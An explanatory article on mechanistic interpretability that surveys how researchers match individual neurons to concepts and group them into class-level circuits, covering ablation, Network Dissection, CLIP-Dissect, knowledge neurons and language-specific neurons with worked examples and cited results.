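# Concept-level circuits in deep networks: grouping neurons by the class or concept they respond to

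## What do neuron, concept, circuit and localisation mean here?

A concept-level circuit is a set of neurons in a trained neural network, together with the connections between them, that researchers tie to a single concept, such as the class "bee", the property "striped", a named person or a kind of task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its parts. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody specifies what each part does. If researchers could find the neurons behind "bee", they could check how the network recognises bees, or remove that ability without affecting the rest. Whether networks divide up in this way is an open question, and it is harder to settle because papers use "neuron", "circuit" and "localised" to mean different things.

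### Neurons and activations

A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a map with one activation per position, and researchers count the whole map (a "channel") as the output of one neuron. For a neuron that detects wheels, the values are high where the wheels are. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes how researchers highlight only the areas where a neuron's activation is in its top 1% and look at what is there.

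Language models are mostly transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block expands the list into a wider set of hidden values, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original width. The neurons are the units that hold these hidden values, and each neuron has one activation per token. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe a neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the other is written back to the stream with a strength set by the activation.

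Measuring before the projection matters because the non-linear function singles out the hidden units as natural coordinates, and the projection then mixes them together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, circuits for matching verbs to their subjects were about a hundred times smaller with hidden activations than with the block's outputs.

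Some papers build circuits from attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger than single neurons. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 of these components, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Classes and concepts

A class is a label that the network learned to predict. A concept is any property of the input that people can name or recognise, so every class is a concept, but most concepts are not classes. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a scene classifier whose labels included "airfield" and "hangar", in which researchers found neurons matching airplanes. An animal classifier may likewise learn to detect fur and paws to help it predict "cat" and "dog". A neuron that responds to fur would then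 fit equally well in either class's group.

Räz also separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. Researchers usually specify a concept through examples, which fixes only the extension, and different concepts can fit the same examples. A network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. "This neuron responds to airplanes" therefore describes only which pictures raise the neuron's activation, and methods for labelling neurons share this limitation.

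### A list, a group and a circuit

Suppose a researcher shows a network a thousand pictures of bees and lists every neuron whose activation rises. The list records a correlation for each neuron, but the neurons may have nothing to do with one another. To show that they work together, the researcher has to demonstrate a joint effect, for instance that the "bee" score depends on them. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, meaning which neurons excite or inhibit which others, and how strongly. The term "neuron group" can refer to either the list or a group that works together.

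The idea of a circuit in this sense goes back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. It made three claims, which its authors labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest direction.
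2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

They described their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. They had found a couple of low-level detectors, such as one for curves, in several image networks.

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 shows what connections add to a list of neurons. Over three layers, the network has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons combine the two and fire for both. A list of dog-responsive neurons would include all of these neurons but wouldn't show how they are connected. The weights also make the account testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will do.

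Later work still uses the term "circuit" but sometimes defines it less strictly. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as nodes plus weighted edges, and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Li and Subramani define a circuit as a set of nodes, with the edges determined by the model's architecture. By the 2020 standard, this is closer to a group than a circuit, because it doesn't describe how the members interact.

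### One neuron per concept, or many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local when each thing has its own unit, and distributed when each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the difference with four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Four on-off neurons can also represent all sixteen combinations, but then no neuron stands for red or for circle. A third code uses eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, with two on at a time. People often call this code distributed too, although every neuron in it has a plain meaning.

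A distributed code can still be localised. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". For example, such a network might represent animals in one set of neurons without reserving any subset of them for bees.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relations.

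A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but it kept all five when each was rare enough.

Rarity helps because features that occur together can interfere with each other. The five features can be drawn as arrows of length one, evenly spaced around a circle. Each feature's reading is how far the current point lies along its arrow. If only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1 for itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 occur together, the same steps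 give zero for both of them and 0.31 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. The scheme works only while such collisions are uncommon.

Real networks do seem to add concepts in roughly this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. Additivity alone is not superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with fewer concepts than neurons would still have polysemantic neurons if its concepts lay along directions not aligned with individual neurons. Researchers disagree about whether to group neurons or directions.

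### Switching neurons off

Activations show when a neuron fires. To find out how the rest of the network uses it, researchers ablate it, meaning they set its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset and see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods can put the network into a state it never reaches on real inputs, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself. Activation patching is less disruptive. It replaces the activation with its value from a run on a similar input, such as a prompt about the Louvre instead of the Colosseum, so that it tests only the effect of the difference between the two prompts.

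Four properties of a group rest on tests of this kind.

A group is **necessary** if removing it damages the behaviour. Because removing any large set of neurons does some harm, Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size and composition for comparison. To measure necessity, they subtract the accuracy after removing the group from the accuracy after removing the random set, then divide the result by the normal accuracy. If a model scores 90% normally, 80% without the random set and 35% without the group, the group's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5.

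**Sufficiency.** A group is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers keep the group and ablate the other neurons. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, calls this the reverse of the necessity test. Arora and colleagues score sufficiency on a scale where 0 is the result with every candidate neuron set to its average value and 1 is the intact model's result. Together, about 200 neurons scored close to 1 at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents".

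"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in patching experiments, where it means that restoring one activation in a disrupted run restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a restored neuron's activation already reflects the computation upstream of it. The last neuron in a chain can therefore pass this test alone, even though the chain needs every neuron in it to produce the answer.

**Specificity.** A group is specific if removing it damages its own concept or task and not others. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) shows why a group can be necessary without being specific. Earlier researchers had identified a "core linguistic region" by finding parameters whose removal hurt a model in many languages, but removing parameters that support the model's general abilities would also do this. Li and Subramani instead hold the task fixed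 and compare the damage from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits.

**Consistency.** A group is consistent if the same neurons recur across examples. Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, collect the neurons that appear in at least half of the circuits, and calculate what share of a typical prompt's circuit this common set covers. A small share casts doubt on whether the task has a single sub-network.

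### Four claims in one sentence

"The concept is localised in this sub-network" can mean that the neurons respond to the concept, that the network needs them for it, that they are sufficient for it, or that they have no other function. These claims are logically separate, and the first is by far the easiest to establish.

Suppose an imaginary classifier has a neuron that detects flowers. Bees in photographs tend to sit on flowers, so the neuron fires on nearly every picture of a bee and is listed under "bee". But its weight to the "bee" output is zero. It feeds the "daisy" output, while two other neurons, one for stripes and one for wings, determine the bee score. Switching the flower neuron off leaves the bee score unchanged. If the flower neuron is kept and the others are removed, the network can no longer recognise a bee. Of the four claims, only the claim that the neuron responds to bees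 is true.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a neuron can also be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose one neuron detects stripes and another detects wings. If the "bee" output requires both, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient, whereas if either is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary. Language models contain redundancy like that in the second case. When researchers disable an attention head that normally performs a task, other heads sometimes take over, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is.

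Yona and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond to an entity are also needed to recall facts about it. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they picked the MLP neuron in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that activated most strongly and consistently across prompts about that entity. Only 131 of the 200 passed a removal test, which required a substantial loss of facts about the entity without a general breakdown. In one clear success, suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama cut a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. However, this suppression was harsher than ordinary ablation because it multiplied the activation by −3, reversing its sign.

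To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, gave the placeholder the average pattern for entities, and switched on the chosen neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it was given the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. This is sufficiency in the weaker sense, because the neuron was enough to select Obama while the rest of the network was intact and could supply the facts.

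*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A set of neurons could meet all four conditions for "bee" and still be just as important for "wasp" and "daisy". Checking whether the neurons serve only "bee" requires tests on other concepts, and those tests cover only the concepts that researchers thought to try.

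## How is a single neuron matched to a concept?

Some methods match a neuron to a concept such as "bee" by comparing the inputs that activate the neuron with the inputs that contain the concept. Others measure how much the neuron contributes to an output, such as the probability of the right answer, regardless of what the neuron detects. The two approaches can give different results. The flower neuron in the example above responds to nearly every picture of a bee but contributes nothing to the bee score.

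### Comparing activations with labelled pictures

People used to label neurons by looking at the pictures that activated them most. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for convolutional networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method measures how well each neuron's activation map outlines each concept:

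1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the neuron's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the pixels that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
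5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels across the dataset, the "wheel" labels cover 3,000, and 400 pixels lie in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400 / 3,600, or about 0.11. That is well above the cut-off, although 600 of the neuron's 1,000 pixels are not on a wheel. An overlap of 154 pixels would have been enough, so passing the cut-off is a weak reason to trust any one label. The cut-off is a reasonable tool for comparing whole networks, which is how Bau and colleagues used it, because they found that changing it altered the number of detectors but not the networks' order.

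Human raters also checked the labels by looking at the 15 images that most activated a neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and judging whether the label described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns. A neuron that detects something missing from Broden can't get a correct automatic label.

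Another experiment, by Bau and colleagues, tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. It replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the network would classify exactly as well if the next layer were adjusted to match. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Neurons therefore match nameable concepts far better than random mixtures do, though carefully chosen mixtures might do better still.

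### Labels without outlines

Marking concepts pixel by pixel is slow and limits the vocabulary. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this labeling by using CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and text into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture. The researcher records the neuron's average activation on each picture, then finds the word whose scores across the pictures most resemble those activations. Any set of words can serve as the vocabulary, and Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

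The result depends heavily on the similarity measure. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. The best measure scored a word higher for fitting the pictures that strongly activate the neuron and lower for fitting pictures in general.

An output neuron's description can be checked directly against the class the neuron predicts. In a scene classifier, Oikarinen and Weng checked the 267 output neurons whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58% of them, and Network Dissection to 44%, even though Network Dissection had the outlines. Hidden neurons have no known class to check against. In a sample of 500, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match.

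MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), produces whole phrases. It can describe a neuron that fires for grass near animals but not for grass alone. Its training data came from about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. For each neuron, three people looked at the 15 most activating images, with the active regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. From these descriptions, one model learned to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to a set of regions E. Another learned p(d), the probability of that description for any neuron. MILAN searches for the phrase with the highest value of

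log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d),

so a vague phrase that would suit many neurons loses marks. On a version of AlexNet that the training had left out, MILAN's agreement with human descriptions was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. It still made odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

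Judging a label only by the images that most activate a neuron can also let through labels that are too broad, since "object" would fit nearly all of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring labels using two sanity checks, one with missing concept labels and one with extra ones. Scores that used only highly activating inputs were among those that failed.

### What a guarantee covers

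*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) formalizes the structure these methods share. A neuron is a function f that gives each input an activation. A concept is a function c that gives each input the probability that the concept is present. The neuron's label is the candidate concept most similar to f, as measured by IoU, accuracy or some other measure. The definition also applies to directions and to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

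Researchers measure similarity on a sample of images, so the concept that scores highest may not be the best match overall. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on this error for any finite list of concepts and a random sample. One measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which a yes-or-no neuron and a yes-or-no concept agree. With 1,000 candidate concepts and 10,000 images, their formula gives a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within 0.023 of its true value. The chosen concept is then at most 0.046 less accurate than the best candidate. They call this faithfulness, but it covers only sampling error. The best candidate may still be a poor description, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the network uses the neuron.

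Their second result concerns stability, meaning whether a different set of images would produce the same label. They resample the images with replacement 100 times, relabel the neuron each time, and collect the most frequent labels until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. That would be false for a polysemantic neuron with two equally good labels. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. In an image classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels were more varied and abstract, such as "fostering". Yan and colleagues suggest that knowing where in the image the neuron fires helps.

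One simulation shows how a high score can mislead. A concept appears in one image in a thousand, and the neuron fires for 90% of those images. The neuron's firing matches the presence or absence of the concept in 95% of all images. But the neuron also fires for about 5% of the images without the concept, and there are so many of these that fewer than 2% of the images that activate it contain the concept.

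### Neurons that fire for their concept and for much else

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, examined the 64 neurons of a late layer in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. They then used Concept Induction, a logic-based method, to search a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia for the description that best separated the two sets.

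To test a label, they retrieved up to 100 new images for it from Google. They set aside 20% of the images and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the rest activated the neuron. This confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 neurons. On the images set aside, 29 of these 32 neurons responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to other neurons' concepts.

The 80% criterion applies only to images of the concept, so a neuron that fired for every image would pass. The confirmed neurons fired for 23% to 78% of the images retrieved for other labels, and 18 of the 32 fired for more than half of those images.

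| Label | Fires for images of its label | Fires for other images |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| skyscraper (neuron 43) | 100% | 67% |
| cars (neuron 28) | 98% | 73% |
| fence | 99% | 78% |

If one image in ten shows a fence, then at these rates a response from the "fence" neuron raises the probability of a fence only from 10% to about 12%. The same calculation gives 28% for the "crosswalk" neuron. The strength of the activation provides more information, because many responses to images without the concept are weak. The "fence" neuron's median activation was 3.07 for fences and 1.61 for other images. The "cars" neuron, however, was one of the three that failed the significance test.

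Earlier work from the same group found similar overlap. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a neuron labeled "bedroom" fired for 97.6% of bedroom images and 63.4% of other images. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) therefore proposes attaching an error margin to each label, which gives the likelihood that an input that activates the neuron belongs under the label.

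*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) directly measured the selectivity of neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. The study used hospital emergency records, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. Its "neurons" are the 192 coordinates of the output vectors from each of TabPFN's 12 layers, not hidden units of MLP blocks.

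For each concept, the method ranks all 2,304 neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. A neuron's saliency is −log(p), where p is the share of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high. Its selectivity is its saliency for that concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts. Unlike the class selectivity index, which compares average activations, this measure depends on ranks, so some neuron always ranks first for a concept, however weakly the two are related.

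Knauer and Rodner found no grandmother cells. In each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron and concept with the best combination of the two scores, and two of the four pairs were statistically significant. The best pair, for congenital malformations, had a selectivity of 0.73. In another task, the neuron with the most information about transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30.

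### Scoring a neuron's contribution

The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises, is an obvious measure of contribution, but it fails when the effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns no contribution to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

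Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues devised the method for inputs such as pixels and words, but it also works for activations.

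How to divide credit between parts that act together is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, gives each half. It adds the parts one at a time, in every order, and averages how much adding each part changes the output.

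*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the Shapley value to neurons. V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S are working and the others are fixed at their average output. A neuron's score is the average of V(S with the neuron) − V(S) over all orders in which neurons can be added, where S contains the neurons added before it. Two redundant neurons therefore share the credit, even though each looks useless when ablated alone. Computing every order is impossible for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou sample orders and focus on neurons that might belong in the top 100.

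In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels before its output, removing the 10 highest-scoring neurons cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random neurons made no difference. To find neurons for one class, Ghorbani and Zou set the performance measure V to the share of that class's images that the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of neurons that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 for "carousel" reduced accuracy on carousels to 8%, compared with 40% when a method based on integrated gradients chose the 20. Overall accuracy held up, but this was likely because the neurons that mattered most for it had already been excluded.

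A high score doesn't show what a neuron detects. One important neuron for "dumbbell" responded to dumbbell shapes, and another to people with visible arms, probably because the two often appear together in photographs.

### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of integrated gradients on neurons in language models in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each MLP neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. To filter out neurons for grammar or vocabulary, they then kept only those that recurred in most rewordings of the same fact.

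This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of rewordings until the average fell between two and five. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different types shared 0.09.

Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The neurons also responded to the fact in ordinary text. The neurons for Dublin being Ireland's capital were far more active for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than for a sentence about enjoying the city. When Dai and colleagues edited the neurons' output weights to replace one answer with another, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they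 edited random neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They traced BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural, so facts aren't the only thing that can be traced to a small set of neurons. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is correct in the singular ("scattered rioting") but usually comes before plurals. This suggests the neuron tracks which words occur together more than it tracks a grammatical rule.

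The effect was also too small to change many answers. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% fall in probability is compatible with this, since an answer that drops from 0.60 to 0.43 may still rank first. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. Whether such patterns count as knowledge depends partly on the definition, but the failed edits are a problem under any definition.

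Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) partly answered this in *Knowledge Localization*, keeping the idea of knowledge neurons but dropping the claim that each fact has a fixed set. They found the neurons for several wordings of each fact and scored consistency as the number that appeared for more than one wording divided by the number that appeared for any. In the language model LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts scored below their consistency threshold under all three search methods. Even the facts above the threshold had an average score below 0.2.

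Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had little effect on the other wordings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score to 0.40 but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons belong to the query and that attention selects among them. This fits the data better than the original thesis but loses much of its appeal, because deleting a fact would require finding the neurons for every way of asking about it.

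### When response and contribution pick different neurons

Dai and colleagues also ran their search using each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score, with every other step unchanged. The resulting groups were almost the same size, at 3.96 neurons per fact, but contained different neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47%, compared with 29.03% for the neurons chosen by attribution. The groups also overlapped far more than those chosen by attribution, with two facts of different types sharing 1.92 neurons on average, nearly half of each group.

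The most active neurons were active almost all the time. Their average activation was 2.47 on text that mentioned both parts of a fact and 2.24 on random text. For neurons chosen by attribution, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02. Ranking by raw activation is therefore a crude test of what a neuron responds to, because it doesn't account for how active the neuron is on other inputs. Comparing activations across inputs might recover some of the neurons this ranking misses. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found that activation differences were crucial for identifying neurons strongly linked to a particular piece of knowledge.

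## How are the neurons that fire for a named class or concept collected into a group?

A neuron that is active on nearly every input can't help to tell classes apart, so researchers who build groups compare each neuron's behaviour across classes. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run many examples of each class through the network.
2. For each neuron and class, record the firing rate, meaning the share of examples on which the activation passes a threshold (often zero).
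3. Compare the neuron's firing rates across the classes.
4. Put the neuron in a class's group if it fires often for that class and seldom for most others.

A neuron that fires for 90% of bee pictures, 10% of wasp pictures and no daisy pictures would belong to the "bee" group, while one that fires for 90% of the pictures in each class would belong to no group. The groups depend on how the researcher defines "often" and "seldom".

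### Scoring selectivity with entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons tied to individual human languages. They ran language models on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language, and counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above zero. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), measures how even a neuron's firing rates are across languages. If pₖ is the firing rate for language k, the first step is to divide each rate by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

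qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The score is the entropy of these shares, where a share of zero adds nothing:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

For rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, this gives 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A neuron with a low score fires mostly for a few languages.

| Firing rates in three languages | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
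| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |

The last neuron fires a tenth as often as the first but gets the same score, because dividing by the total discards the overall rate. Tang and colleagues therefore add a minimum firing rate. They take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assign each one to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In LLaMA-2 70B, an open language model, that minimum was 0.515.

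The minimum would exclude a neuron that fired on half of all French tokens and never in another language, even though its entropy would be zero. The rule therefore favours neurons that respond to something present in most of a language's text, and leaves out neurons for rarer things, such as one French verb ending.

In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Six languages had groups of roughly 5,000 to 6,200 neurons each, while English had only 836. The seven group sizes add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 groups on average. Most of the selected neurons were near the beginning or end of the network. The second layer alone had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a common form and the last layers convert that form back into words.

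They then set each group's activations to zero. Perplexity rose mainly for the group's own language. The model's written answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, were less tidy:

| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
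| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Each language's score worsened most when its own group was removed, and removing random neurons did little harm. By this measure the groups are necessary, but some are not very specific. Removing the Spanish neurons worsened the French score almost as much as removing the French neurons did. Removing the Vietnamese neurons worsened the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the Vietnamese score by 0.96.

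Raising the activation of a group could also change which language the model wrote in. LLaMA-2 often answered foreign-language questions in the wrong language. When Tang and colleagues raised a language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the model answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%.

### What the language groups respond to

A neuron that fires on more than half of a language's tokens might be responding to the language's script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by rewriting Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and running LAPE on both versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for the two versions of a language was typically below 0.3 (intersection over union). The neurons for the rewritten text also had almost no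 overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words in each sentence made much less difference, and for languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap often stayed above 0.7. A "Hindi" neuron chosen by LAPE is therefore more likely to depend on Hindi's written form than on its grammar.

Other work questions whether the groups matter much to what a model can do. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) removed LAPE's neurons from LLaMA2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Removing the English neurons left the English score at 45.8%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 42.5%. Removing the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%. Le and Li then chose neurons by attribution, tracing the model's output score back through the layers. Removing the Vietnamese neurons chosen this way cut the Vietnamese score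 to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It also cut the English score to 35.2%, so these neurons were more necessary than LAPE's but far from exclusive to Vietnamese. Dai and colleagues found the same gap between response and contribution with knowledge neurons. The conflict with Tang and colleagues may partly reflect the tests, because a model could need its Vietnamese neurons to write Vietnamese but not to choose among four answers.

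Part of the problem is that LAPE counts only activations above zero. A neuron that is positive on every token in every language but far higher in French would get the worst possible LAPE score. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the distribution of each neuron's activations in each language and measures the area that each pair of distributions shares, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. It then splits the languages into the two sets whose distributions overlap least, and keeps the neuron if that overlap is small enough. It labels the neuron with the smaller set of languages.

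In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons with their averages for other languages did no measurable damage to the model's English. Doing the same to the new English group raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of the new English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so counting positive activations could not have found them.

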